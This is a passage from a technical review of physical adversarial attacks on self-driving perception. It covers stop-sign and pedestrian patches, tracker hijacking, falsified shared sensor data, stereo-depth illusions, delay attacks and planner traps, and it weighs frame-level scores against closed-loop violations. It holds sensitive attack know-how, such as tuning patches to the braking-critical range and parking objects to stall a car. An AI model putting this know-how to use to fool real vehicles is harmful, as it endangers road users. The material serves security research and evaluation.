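| RP2, YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 66.4% | 5 points |
| SIB, YOLOv3 | 53.1% | 44.5% | 9 points |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 44.5% | 9 points |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 26.0% | 15 points |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% | 5 points |

FTE has a much lower success rate against YOLOv5 than RP2 has against YOLOv2, but once the baseline is subtracted, its effect on the detector is about three times as large.

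Even RP2's 5-point difference overstates the attack's effect. Nearly all of it comes from the band between 4 and 5 metres, which is one metre long but counts as much as bands five times its length. Weighting each band by its length cuts the difference to about 1 point. A car at 25 mph needs 10 metres to stop under its hardest braking, so hiding the sign at 4 or 5 metres is too late to affect whether the car stops in time. Between 10 and 20 metres, where a detection could still have changed the outcome, YOLOv2 detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one.

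The RP2 runs therefore provide very little evidence that trackers and planners compensate for a detector's errors, because the patch caused few errors at the distances that mattered. FTE against YOLOv5 is a much better test. The patch cut the detection rate from 52.3 percent to 3.9 percent between 30 and 35 metres, and from 89.4 to 48.4 percent between 25 and 30 metres. The car still stopped when travelling at 35 mph, a speed from which the hardest stop takes about 20 metres. Between 20 and 25 metres, the detector found the attacked sign in 88.2 percent of frames, which was usually enough to start a track before the last possible braking point.

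### How firm is the zero?

Five pairs at three speeds make 15 combinations, or 150 runs. Some of these runs could not have shown an effect of the attack.

The study's results for clean signs don't fully agree. Its main results list no violations with a clean sign for any detector from 25 to 35 mph. A later comparison of the original attacks with redesigned versions leaves out YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph. Wang and colleagues explain that they included only speeds at which there were no violations with a clean sign, which implies that there were some in the cases they left out.

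The filmed detection rates support the omission. YOLOv2 never detected the clean sign beyond 20 metres, and a car at 35 mph needs slightly more than 20 metres to stop even with the hardest braking, so it should have overrun the line even without an attack. Four of the 15 combinations, including both attacks on YOLOv3, are at these speeds, and their zeros are not reliable evidence that the patches failed.

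The three combinations with Faster R-CNN also add almost no evidence. Wang and colleagues had no code from the attacks' designers, so they rebuilt RP2 and FTE and printed sign images that SIB's designers had shared. Their copy of Faster R-CNN missed the SIB sign in 47 percent of frames between 40 and 45 metres but detected it in every closer frame, so the sign couldn't test the rest of the stack. Wang and colleagues call the result anomalous and suggest that their copy differed from the detector the attack was built for.

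That leaves eight combinations, or 80 runs, in which the car could stop for a clean sign and the attack had some effect on the detector at closer range.

Dropping detections independently at random is another possible weakness because it understates long runs of misses, but its effect in this study is limited. At 25 mph, under both attacks on YOLOv3 and the one on YOLOv5, the detector still found the sign in every filmed frame between 15 and 10 metres, so there were no misses to cluster. The attacks on YOLOv3 at 30 mph and the attack on YOLOv5 at 35 mph caused misses in 10 to 13 percent of frames in the last five metres before the minimum braking distance. If all those misses fell in the same few approaches, the car would overrun the line in roughly 10 to 13 percent of runs. At that rate, ten runs would include no overruns about a quarter to a third of the time.

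A bigger concern is that the 400 frames were filmed on a few sunny days, so they can't be treated as 400 independent approaches. If a patch works much better in other light, it could affect every frame of an approach at once, and no reshuffling of the recorded frames would reveal this.

The zero violation rate also depends on hard braking. Wang and colleagues ran FTE against YOLOv5 at 35 mph with three tracker settings and two braking rates. When the car braked hard, at 6.0 metres per second squared, the original attack caused no violations with any tracker setting. At the normal rate of 3.4 metres per second squared, it caused violations in 20 percent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50 percent with Autoware.AI's. The average across all six combinations was 18 percent.

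Some of those violations may have happened without the patch. A normal stop from 35 mph takes 36 metres, and YOLOv5 detected the clean sign in only a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 metres. Wang and colleagues give no results for a clean sign at this braking rate, so the patch's contribution is unknown. Still, their conclusion that existing attacks cannot cause any system-level effect is too broad. It holds for the stop-sign attacks they tested when the car can and does brake at its maximum rate.

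It does not extend to other objects. In the same study, Wang and colleagues tested an existing T-shirt pattern that hides a pedestrian from the detector. Without redesign, the pattern led to collisions in about 47 percent of runs on average. The rate ranged from zero against YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 at 25 mph to 100 percent against YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph.

### Results from other stacks

Some later closed-loop tests have used much simpler driving systems. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports a test in the CARLA simulator in which the car began constant braking as soon as its detector identified a stop sign with high enough confidence. The car stopped correctly for a clean sign but drove past an attacked one.

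That car was travelling at 85 km/h (53 mph), far faster than the cars in the other studies. At the maximum braking rate Wang and colleagues used, it would need about 46 metres to stop, so the attack only had to hide the sign while it was still small and distant to cause a violation. In their study, none of the three YOLO models detected even a clean sign between 40 and 45 metres. The test shows that a wrong detection can affect braking when there is little processing between the two, but it doesn't contradict the failures at 25 to 35 mph.

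*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a stop-sign patch in CARLA with a driving system called OpenCDA. It used one of the redesigned patches from the 2023 study, so its results are weak evidence about the original attacks, but they show how the effect of speed depends on the driving system. The car began to stop only after detecting the sign in at least three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. With a clean sign, it stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h (12 to 25 mph). With the patch and no defence, it missed more stops as its speed rose. At 40 km/h, it missed more than half of them even after the researchers had shifted the patch's brightness more than halfway towards that of its surroundings.

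ShapeShifter showed the opposite pattern in 2022, succeeding only at the lowest speed. It had to hide the sign for longer than the two seconds that the tracker kept it in memory, and a slow car spends more time in the range where the patch works. In the OpenCDA test, the patch only had to keep the car from confirming the sign, which required three detections. A faster car records fewer frames on its approach, so the detector has fewer chances to find the sign.

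Other researchers have used PASS to test appearing attacks. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a car running YOLOv3 never stopped for fake stop signs made with the earlier attacks in the comparison, but it stopped in every trial of the paper's new attack, DiffSign. DiffSign fooled the detector from as far as 30 metres away, compared with about 15 metres for a fake sign made with SIB.

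## Do the same attacks work on cars sold to the public?

The simulated stacks were open, so researchers could see what the detector found in every frame, but outsiders testing a car from a dealer usually see only the end result. Many new cars show the driver the traffic signs their cameras have recognised, and Wang, Xie and colleagues used that display for the first large-scale test of sign attacks on production cars. Ningfei Wang had also led the 2023 stop-sign simulations.

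### Thirty combinations on four cars

The team borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024. They agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the cars, so they added a decoy and published a list of five models: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They call the tested cars C1 to C4. C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise only speed-limit signs, and C2 recognises both, which makes five pairings of car and sign.

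Wang and colleagues used RP2, SIB and FTE, the three published hiding attacks whose printed signs had already fooled models they weren't built for. They again worked without the designers' code, rebuilding all three attacks with advice from the original teams. The cars' models were unknown, so they made one version of each attack against YOLOv5 and another against Faster R-CNN as surrogates. Three attacks, two surrogates and five pairings give 30 combinations.

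The team ran the tests on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, with the signs positioned as US traffic law requires. Each approach began about 50 metres away, too far for the car to recognise even a clean sign, and the car drove at 5 mph, the speed limit there. The team ran each combination three times. They counted an attack as successful if the display did not show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign. They judged speed limits at this later point because these cars update the displayed limit only when they are halfway past the sign.

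The cars displayed the clean sign in all 15 baseline runs. Of the 30 attack combinations, 28 failed every time. The other two, RP2 made with Faster R-CNN and SIB made with YOLOv5, succeeded every time, both against C2 with a stop sign.

| Attack | Success on other models in the original papers | Success on production cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 10% (3 of 30 runs) |
| SIB | 46.1% | 10% (3 of 30 runs) |
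| FTE | 89.8% | 0% (0 of 30 runs) |
| Average | 51.6% | 6.67% (6 of 90 runs) |

FTE, the attack with the best score on open models, never worked on a car. But the two columns measure different things. FTE's 89.8 percent matches the average of four figures in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which introduced the attack. Those figures are the percentages of frames in which it fooled Faster R-CNN (95.0), SSD (95.4), RetinaNet (71.0) and CenterNet (97.6). The car figures are percentages of complete runs, so the fall from 51.6 to 6.67 percent reflects both a harder target and stricter scoring.

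Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. I would not rely on that figure, because they count all the sales of all five brands on the list, including the decoy's, and assume that one model represents a brand's whole range.

The tests also did not measure whether a car braked or changed speed. They covered the car's camera and recognition software, which is much more than a detector alone, but only up to what the dashboard showed.

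### What the cars remember

The attacks did so much worse than expected that the team looked for a cause in the cars. They parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, hid the sign, and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Then they drove past the spot where the sign had been. If the car had stored a speed limit, the limit would appear on the display as the car passed the spot. A stored stop sign would stay on the display until the car passed the spot and then disappear.

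C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory in every trial, while C1 never did. The three cars kept it even when it was visible for one second and the car then waited a minute. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation. Unlike an ordinary tracker, these cars kept the sign until they had driven past its position, however long that took. This suits speed limits because a new limit takes effect at the sign, just as it leaves the camera's view.

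This memory makes it harder for an attacker to hide a sign and easier to fake one. If the car recognises a real sign at any point on the approach, it will display the sign at the right moment. A hiding attack therefore has to work at every point where the car could recognise the sign, while an appearing attack has to work only once.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an approach divided into two stretches. A hiding attack that fails in every frame of one stretch and succeeds in every frame of the other succeeds in 50 percent of frames on average. But the car recognises the sign in the stretch where the attack fails and remembers it, so the attack's success rate on the whole system is 0 percent. An appearing attack with the same pattern also averages 50 percent, but its success rate on the whole system is 100 percent because the car recognises the fake sign in the stretch where the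 attack works and remembers it.

### Turning frame scores into a success rate

To generalise the example, the team divide the approach into segments of length *v* × *t*, where *v* is the car's speed and *t* is the shortest time the car needs to memorise a sign. Let *f*₁ to *f*ₘ be the attack's success rates in the *m* segments. If the segments are independent, the rule that hiding needs every segment and appearing needs only one gives:

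- hiding success = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₘ
- appearing success = 1 − (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *f*ₘ)

A hiding attack's overall success rate cannot exceed its rate in its worst segment, and an appearing attack's cannot fall below its rate in its best segment. When the two have equal frame scores, hiding is therefore never easier than appearing. With five segments at 50 percent each, hiding succeeds 3.1 percent of the time and appearing 96.9 percent. This difference of about 94 points is consistent with Wang and colleagues' statement that the gap can reach 93.8 points or more.

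The formulas can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. In a road test at 20 to 30 km/h, *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* reports that FTE's hiding attack fooled YOLOv5 in 96.5 percent of frames and its appearing attack in 60.5 percent, so hiding looks easier. The test covered the last 30 metres, about five seconds of driving. If a car needs one second to memorise a sign, and each attack's success rate stays at its average throughout, the formulas give overall success rates of 84 percent for hiding and 99 percent for appearing.

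Wang and colleagues recalculated published results in this way and found the same kind of reversal. For earlier attacks whose designers had full access to the model, the success rate fell from about 56 percent to about 7 percent. In some cases, a change in attack design that raised the frame score by more than 20 points raised the system-level rate by only 1 point.

These are estimates for a simplified car. Because a printed patch's misses come in clusters, multiplying the segments' rates probably overstates how hard hiding is. The formulas also treat a share of frames as the chance of getting through a whole segment. If the detector finds a sign in half the frames of one second, the car might memorise it almost every time or almost never, depending on a rule that only the manufacturer knows. One second was the shortest exposure the team tried, so *t* may be smaller.

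At 5 mph a car covers 2.2 metres a second, so with *t* at one second, a 50-metre approach contains about 22 segments. At 30 mph it contains three or four. A patch with a 90 percent chance of hiding the sign in each segment would succeed on about 10 percent of approaches at 5 mph, but on about 70 percent at 30 mph. If memory defeated the attacks, the slow test gave the cars many more chances to recognise the sign than they would get on an ordinary road, and the 28 failures make the cars look safer than they are.

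### Did memory defeat the attacks?

Wang and colleagues describe memory only as one potential major factor, and their results do not fit that explanation neatly. C1, the car without the memory, resisted all six stop-sign attacks, while C2, which had it, was the only car that any attack fooled. If memory were the main protection, C1 should have been easier to fool.

C1 is weaker counter-evidence than it seems, though. The shortest wait in the memory test was 20 seconds, and a 50-metre approach at 5 mph takes about 22. A car that stored signs for only 15 seconds would have failed the memory test but still retained the sign for most of the approach. The scoring rule may also have affected the result. An attack on a stop sign fails if the car displays the sign before passing it, so one brief recognition could be enough to defeat the attack even if the car doesn't retain the sign.

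The results for C2 are more informative because the team tested six attacked stop signs on the same car, and its memory was the same each time. RP2 worked when the team had made it with Faster R-CNN but not with YOLOv5, and SIB worked with YOLOv5 but not with Faster R-CNN. Memory alone can't explain why two patterns worked and four did not, so the patterns must have differed in how well they fooled C2's recognition model.

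This suggests that the attacks may instead have failed on the other cars because the patterns did not transfer. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* shows that an attack can transfer badly even between open models. In its digital tests, a fake stop sign made with SIB fooled YOLOv3, the model SIB was built for, in 98.6 percent of images, but it fooled Faster R-CNN in 20.4 percent and each of six other detectors in less than 7 percent. Those figures are for an appearing attack, but a hiding patch can be just as specialised. If a patch has no effect on a car's model at any distance, the car will display the sign whether or not it has a memory.

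An attack that transfers well between open models may still fail on a commercial car. FTE's hiding attack transferred well to four other detectors, but all of them were trained on the same set of sign images, and a carmaker's model was probably trained on different ones. The rebuilt attacks may also have been weaker than the originals, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge some differences in performance.

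The memory explanation also has some support. When the team adjusted published transfer results for memory, the success rate for hiding attacks was about 13 percent, fairly close to the 6.67 percent on the cars. Memory could therefore account for most of the drop even if the cars' models were as easy to fool as the open ones. But the rate on the cars would be just as low if 28 of the patches never worked at all.

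Tests with a parked car could separate the two causes. Testers could place an attacked sign at 5-metre intervals from the car, check whether the car recognises it at each distance, and clear the car's memory between checks. If the car recognises the sign at every distance, the patch did not transfer. If the patch hides the sign at most distances but not all, the car's memory is what makes the partly successful attack fail. Repeating the drives at 25 or 30 mph on a closed track would also help, because hiding attacks should do much better at those speeds if memory is the cause.

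### Tests on other production cars

Harman, a supplier of car electronics, ran an earlier and different test, described in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019). The team altered speed-limit signs so that a model would read the wrong number. They generated about 1,500 designs, displayed them on a television screen, and captured them with a camera from various angles. About 100 designs fooled a second model in more than 90 percent of the views in which it could read the clean sign. The team then chose a final set by hand, printed it at full size, and drove one production car past the signs on a test track at 30 to 70 km/h.

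About 40 percent of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that did fooled it on almost every lap. Morgulis and colleagues counted a sign as successful if the car reported the wrong limit or if its sign-recognition system froze, which it unexpectedly did for about a minute. They counted it as a failure if the car did not react to the sign, though Wang and colleagues would have counted that as a success. The 40 percent was also calculated only from signs that had passed heavy screening.

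That screening is realistic, however, because someone who wants to fool a particular model of car can make hundreds of designs, discard the weak ones, and needs only one that works. Before the screening, Morgulis and colleagues expected fewer than 5 percent of their signs to transfer. Wang and colleagues printed six versions of each type of sign without comparable selection, so the low success rate is better evidence of how published attacks perform as they are than of what a patient attacker could achieve.

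FTE's designers had also fooled a production car, an unnamed new model that recognised only speed limits. It did not display the limit after passing their altered 40 km/h sign. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier studies of this kind tried each attack only once. A single pass can show that an attack is possible, but the 30 failures in the later study suggest that FTE does not generally work on cars.

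All 30 combinations in that study were hiding attacks. UC Irvine (2025), where most of the team worked, announced that the researchers had shown cars could miss real signs and see nonexistent ones. In the same announcement, Wang said the memory makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". The vehicle tests support the claim about missed signs for one car, while the claim about nonexistent signs rested on the memory experiment and the formulas.

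More direct evidence came in November 2025, when Wang and colleagues tested DiffSign on two production cars from leading brands. DiffSign uses an image generator to make a poster that people tend to see as street art or a logo but a detector classifies as a traffic sign. The team placed the posters straight ahead of the car or off to the side and drove past ten times in each scenario while someone in the back seat watched the display. Between runs, they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, so that one success could not carry over to the next. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign in 97 percent of runs.

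The memory explanation predicts this result, but the test has the same weakness as the earlier study. DiffSign transfers unusually well, fooling eight open detectors in 82.7 percent of digital images on average, compared with 17.0 percent for SIB. Its success on the cars could come from better transfer, memory, or both, and the team did not report a hiding attack on the same two cars. They also argue that memory would raise DiffSign's success with a fake stop sign at night from 47.8 percent of frames to 100 percent at system level. They inferred this from filmed frames, since the car tests used other signs on a sunny afternoon.

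### How manufacturers have responded

Wang and colleagues told the manufacturers of the tested cars, including the maker of C2, about their results. Because of the anonymity agreement, C2 owners can't learn from the study that an attack works on their car.

*PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) studied how flashing emergency lights affect object detection, which an attacker could exploit by switching on such lights near a road. The team recorded the lights with the cameras of seven driver-assistance products, including a Tesla Model 3, and ran the footage through open detectors. In one example, a detector's confidence that an object was a car fell from 0.98 with the lights off to 0.03 with them on. Because the team had no access to Tesla's own detectors, they warn that the cars themselves may behave differently.

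Tesla said it appreciated the information, but that "adversarial modifications to the environment" fall outside its bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting security flaws. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, told Feldman and colleagues that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights.

*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes a similar disclosure, made to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and the chipmaker OnSemi. Its experiments also used only open models and public data. Both teams gave the companies a reason to test their own systems, but could not tell them whether those systems would fail.

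## When do component tests understate the danger?

Component scores can also make an attack look weaker than it is. The published stop-sign patches hid signs in many frames but didn't make the simulated cars run the stop signs. When Wang and colleagues redesigned two of those attacks, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average, though in some cases the frame score barely changed. Other attacks need only a few frames to work, and some work even when every detection is correct.

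### Moving the errors to the distances that matter

Wang and colleagues changed the simulated views of the sign that designers use to optimise a patch. Their first change was to match the mix of sign sizes that a camera records as a car approaches. Earlier designers had sampled sizes evenly, but at constant speed the sign's image grows slowly while the car is far away and quickly at the end. The number of frames at each width *s* is therefore proportional to 1/*s*², so the camera records about four times as many frames in which the sign is 30 pixels wide as frames in which it is 60.

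The second change was to optimise the patch only for the sizes at which the sign appears within the system-critical range, where a missed detection can still affect whether the car stops. In simulation, a version of RP2 optimised for signs 30 to 100 pixels wide hid the sign from YOLOv2 in 68 percent of frames between 10 and 15 metres and in 81 percent between 15 and 20. A version optimised for 30 to 416 pixels hid it in 0 and 1 percent of frames at those distances. The wider-range version did far better at 4 to 5 metres (99 percent against 7), but at that distance a car travelling at 25 mph can no longer stop in time even if it detects the sign.

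Wang and colleagues then printed the new patches, filmed them on a real road and ran the simulated car as before. The table shows each attack at the highest speed at which the car reliably stopped for a clean sign. Each cell gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign, averaged over all distances, followed by the share of runs in which the car crossed the line.

| Version of the attack | RP2, YOLOv2, 25 mph | FTE, YOLOv3, 30 mph | FTE, YOLOv5, 35 mph |
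|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.2% / 0% | 53.3% / 0% | 41.0% / 0% |
| Realistic sizes only | 74.2% / 90% | 53.6% / 0% | 42.0% / 30% |
| Critical range only | 78.6% / 100% | 54.0% / 30% | 46.3% / 40% |
| Both changes | 87.8% / 100% | 70.4% / 100% | 62.3% / 100% |

Restricting RP2 to the critical range raised its violation rate from 0 to 100 percent but its frame score by only about 7 points. The frame score rose so little because YOLOv2 misses even a clean sign beyond 20 metres, so five of the nine distance bands were at or near 100 percent regardless of the patch. Between 10 and 20 metres, the share of frames without a detection rose from 45 to 78 percent.

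The tracker then magnified the difference. A car at 25 mph needs about 10 metres to stop, and its camera records about nine frames between 15 and 10 metres from the sign. YOLOv2 found the sign in 76 percent of those frames with the original patch and in 42 percent with the redesigned one. If detections are independent from frame to frame, the chance of four consecutive detections, which are needed to start a track, falls from 71 percent to 12 percent. The simulated car stopped in all ten runs with the original patch, so it must have had slightly more leeway than this calculation allows.

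Frame scores also fail to rank attacks on different detectors. The fully redesigned FTE patch scored 62 percent against YOLOv5 and caused a violation in every run at 35 mph, while the original RP2 scored 71 percent and caused none at 25 mph.

Each violation rate comes from ten runs, so a rise from 0 to 30 percent is a difference of three runs. RP2 against YOLOv2 is also an unusually easy case for the attack, because with that detector the car had only about 10 metres of road to detect a clean sign and still stop. At 25 mph, the redesigned FTE caused violations in 40 percent of runs against YOLOv3 and none against YOLOv5. Adding a smoothing term to the YOLOv5 patch led to one violation in ten runs, even though the average frame score fell by about a point.

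The FTE result is more robust at 35 mph. The original patch caused violations in an average of 18 percent of runs across a range of tracker settings and braking rates, while the redesigned one caused them in about 98 percent across the same range. All the redesigned patches assume an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, and nobody in the study tested them on a real self-driving car.

### Pedestrians

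For the T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians, the same redesign raised the collision rate from about 47 to 82 percent of simulated runs.

Against YOLOv5, the new pattern raised the average frame score only from 53 to 56 percent, but it raised collisions at 25 mph from none to 70 percent of runs. The average rose so little because the new pattern was less effective than the old one beyond 35 metres. Between 10 and 15 metres, it hid the pedestrian in 62 percent of frames, compared with 17 percent for the old one. Against YOLOv2, the frame score fell from 67 to 64 percent while collisions at 25 mph rose from two in ten runs to five in ten, although a difference that small could be chance.

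These results are less certain than those for stop signs, because Wang and colleagues digitally added the pattern to recorded video and give no collision rate for a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt. Some of the 47 percent may therefore reflect the detectors' poor performance without an attack, especially YOLOv2's at the higher speeds. The rise from 47 to 82 percent is better evidence, because both patterns were tested on the same detectors.

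### Three frames that redirect a tracker

A hiding attack has to last longer than the tracker's memory. Tracker hijacking, an attack designed by Jia and colleagues, exploits this memory. Suppose a car passes a parked vehicle that has a patch on its back. For a frame or two, the patch makes the detector lose the true box around the parked vehicle and report a similarly shaped box slightly closer to the middle of the road. The false box still overlaps the tracker's forecast, so the tracker matches it to the existing track and updates the vehicle's estimated velocity. The Kalman filter then forecasts more movement toward the middle of the road.

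The attacker chooses the largest shift that the tracker will still accept as a match. When the patch stops working, the true box may be too far from the forecast to rejoin its old track. Under the research setting at 30 frames a second, the old track can drift across the road for up to two seconds, and the tracker needs six more detections of the real vehicle before listing it again.

Jia and colleagues tested the attack on the same 20 recorded clips as the hiding patch, with YOLOv3 as the detector. The attack needed two to three consecutive frames on average. With three frames it succeeded almost every time, whereas hiding the object for three frames worked in at most 25 percent of cases. A single frame was enough in 30 or 50 percent of cases, depending on how much weight the Kalman filter gave to new detections. Altering three of the 90 frames in a three-second clip would give a frame score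 of 3.3 percent.

The attack can also make a car ahead appear to move out of the lane. This version looks less dangerous under the research setting, because the real car is missing from the tracker's list for only 0.2 seconds, or 2.7 metres of travel at 30 mph. A parked vehicle that seems to pull out for two seconds gives a planner much more time to brake. Apollo's tracker would drop the false track after six misses, so dropping tracks quickly makes it easier to hide an object but also limits this kind of deception.

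The team altered the frames digitally and tested the system only up to the tracker. Closed-loop evidence for a similar mechanism came in 2026 from cars that share sensor data.

### Half a metre at a time

In collaborative perception, nearby vehicles exchange sensor data by radio so that each can detect objects its own sensors cannot. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, studied what happens when one participant sends false data. Their attacker shifts the apparent position of a real vehicle by no more than half a metre in any frame, without inventing or removing a vehicle.

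Many detection tests count a box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of their combined area. For a car 1.8 metres wide, a box half a metre to one side still scores about 57 percent and passes. One attack placed the box near the chosen position, by its designers' measure, in 75 to 94 percent of single-frame trials on simulated data. A standard detection test can miss such an attack because each error is small.

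The errors grow as they pass through the stack. On recorded driving, half-metre shifts over three frames put the tracked position off by about 1.4 metres, and the prediction software turned that into an error of roughly 3 to 5 metres in the vehicle's predicted path. A car in the next lane then appears to be changing lanes.

Zhang and colleagues then ran a full self-driving stack in closed loop in the CARLA simulator. The false data caused needless braking on nine of 12 clear roads where the car cruised normally without an attack. On average the car lost 11.7 km/h, about half its speed, within a second. In ten other runs, the attacker made a stopped vehicle that partly blocked the lane appear to be out of the way. The car braked late in four of them, when it was less than 1.5 seconds from a collision instead of 2.6.

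The samples are small and the software is open-source research code. The attacker also has to be an accepted member of the sharing group and know the detection model. Still, the result shows that defences that look for large discrepancies can miss small ones. One existing check, which compares the space that different vehicles report as occupied, caught fewer than 5 percent of shifts below half a metre. The team's own defence, which examines the data for each nearby object separately, flagged the attack in all 22 closed-loop runs.

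The volume of false data is a poor predictor of its effect. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) reports closed-loop tests of false messages between vehicles. The test without an attack had 66 collisions. Flooding the network produced the most attack messages, 234,637, but only 65 collisions, while false reports of speed and motion led to 105 collisions.

A visual pattern can also cause small position errors. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a case in which camouflage displaced another vehicle's detected position by 0.42, 0.77 and 1.16 metres in three successive frames. The vehicle appeared to drift towards the self-driving car's path, and the planner aborted an overtaking manoeuvre.

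The same problem affects software that maps the road as the car drives. In *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), one attack moved the edge of a turn slightly closer to the car. This attack lowered the map's accuracy score less than one that straightened the turn, but still led to planned paths that crossed the road boundary.

### A brief illusion and a late answer

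A false obstacle close ahead may need to last only a moment, because the car has to react quickly. *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, September 2026) reports an attack on stereo cameras, which estimate distance from two lenses. The software looks for the same point in both images and calculates its distance from the difference in position. With a repeating pattern, many points look alike, so the software can match the wrong pair.

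On the ZED2, a commercial camera, the attack made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a real driving test, half a second of the illusion triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. Half a second is 10 percent of the frames in a five-second approach. Bhupathiraju and colleagues also made the attack work in the CARLA simulator at up to 40 km/h. At that speed, a car covers 5.6 metres in half a second.

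According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and part of it then appeared closer than it was. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, warned that a sudden stop could endanger the vehicles behind. She also said the error can occur without an attacker, since an ordinary fence's stripes also form a repeating pattern.

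Delay is another harm that a count of missed objects leaves out. *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) exploits the tracker's memory to slow the car's computer. Its altered images make the detector report many false objects in one part of the image after another. The tracker keeps each of them for a while after it disappears, and must compare every new detection with the whole list. This added 2.9 times as much delay as earlier attacks, which had targeted only the detector. At 30 mph, a car travels another 1.3 metres before it can respond for each extra tenth of a second of delay.

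In simulated tests with Apollo, SlowTrack's crash rate was about 95 percent according to the paper's abstract and 70 percent according to its introduction, compared with about 30 percent for earlier attacks. In those tests, the attack changed the image digitally. *SlowPerception* (2024) tested delay attacks under physical-world conditions. In its simulations, SlowTrack caused no collisions or stop-sign violations, while a new attack designed for those conditions caused them in 97 percent of cases on average.

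### When every detection is correct

A car can fail even if its perception software makes no mistake. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched the planners of Apollo and Autoware for situations in which harmless objects make the car give up a reasonable manoeuvre. They placed simulated boxes, bicycles, pedestrians and vehicles where traffic rules allow them and where a sensible driver would carry on, then varied the positions to bring the planner closer to changing its decision. They found nine flaws. Seven could stop the car permanently, one could otherwise keep it from reaching its destination, and one could cause an emergency stop.

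One of the flaws came from Autoware's fixed safety margin, which required 1.2 metres of clearance between the car and any obstacle on either side. On a narrow lane 2.7 metres wide, an attacker could put a cardboard box more than 80 centimetres beyond each edge, and the planner would find no path between them. In simulation, the car stopped about 10 metres short of the boxes. It was still there half an hour later, and nothing in the code would make it move on.

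The team checked this with real sensor data. They marked out a lane in a parking lot, put a box and a trash can beside it, and had a person drive a car with a LiDAR sensor along the lane. When Autoware was run on the recording, in every frame it detected both objects correctly and its planner decided to stop. A component test of the detector would have given this attack a success rate of zero. Because a person was driving, only the closed-loop simulation shows the car stopping.

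Apollo had a similar problem at four-way stops. It waited for any vehicle or bicycle that had arrived first, and counted a bicycle as waiting if it was within 5 metres of the centre of a lane. Two bicycles parked by the roadside could therefore keep the car waiting indefinitely at an otherwise empty intersection.

These are not strictly adversarial attacks, because no model has made an error, but an attacker can use two ordinary objects to get the same result as a successful appearing attack. Wan and colleagues attribute only one of the nine flaws to a probable programming mistake. The rest come from cautious rules, which a developer can't simply remove because they may prevent accidents elsewhere. The planners date from 2022 or earlier, and current versions may behave differently.

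Ordinary objects can also cause driving errors by affecting perception. In *Natural Adversaries*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) rearranged common roadside objects within road-design guidelines, without patches, and caused Apollo to break 15 of 24 traffic laws.

### What a low score can rule out

If a hiding attack's frame score stays low throughout the system-critical range, that is good evidence the attack will fail. With the original FTE patch, for example, YOLOv5 found the stop sign in nearly every frame between 20 and 10 metres. A car using that detector at 25 mph would be tracking the sign in time to stop.

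An average miss rate over the whole approach can understate the danger. At 25 mph, a camera recording 20 frames a second captures about 73 frames between 45 and 4 metres. Six misses in a row, or 8 percent of those frames, would be enough to defeat Apollo's tracker if they came immediately before the last possible braking point and the car had not yet begun to slow.

Component tests can also understate the danger when their score doesn't measure the relevant error. A count of missed objects won't reveal a bounding box that is half a metre out of place or an output that arrives too late. No perception score covers planning errors, such as a planner keeping the car waiting for parked bicycles.

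Even a score of zero at every distance applies only to the patch tested. Wang and colleagues redesigned attacks that had caused no violations, and the new versions caused violations in most runs with the same detectors and simulated car. A manufacturer that tests only published patches learns how its detector handles those patches, but an attacker who knows the car's approximate stopping distance can design a different one.

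## How should success against a driving system be measured?

The measure of an attack's success should match the attacker's goal for the car. Researchers use at least eight measures, which can give conflicting results for the same drive.

### One approach to a stop sign, scored eight ways

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph with a camera recording 20 frames a second. Its detector can recognise an unpatched sign from 30 metres, but a patch hides this one until the car is 14 metres away. The tracker needs four detections, so it registers the sign at about 11.5 metres, and the car brakes as hard as it can. The car needs 15 metres to stop, so it ends up 3.5 metres past the line. When the car is still 10 metres before the line, a truck pulls out and blocks the junction 8 metres past the line.

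With a clean sign, the car would have started braking normally at 26 metres and stopped at the line. The table compares the two runs, counting frames between 45 and 4 metres from the sign.

| Measure | Clean sign | Attacked sign |
|---|---|---|
| Frames in which the detector misses the sign | 30% | 73% |
| Highest share of misses in any 50 consecutive frames | 46% | 94% |
| Frames missed in the system-critical range (30 to 15 m) | 0% | 100% |
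| Violation | No | Yes, by 3.5 m |
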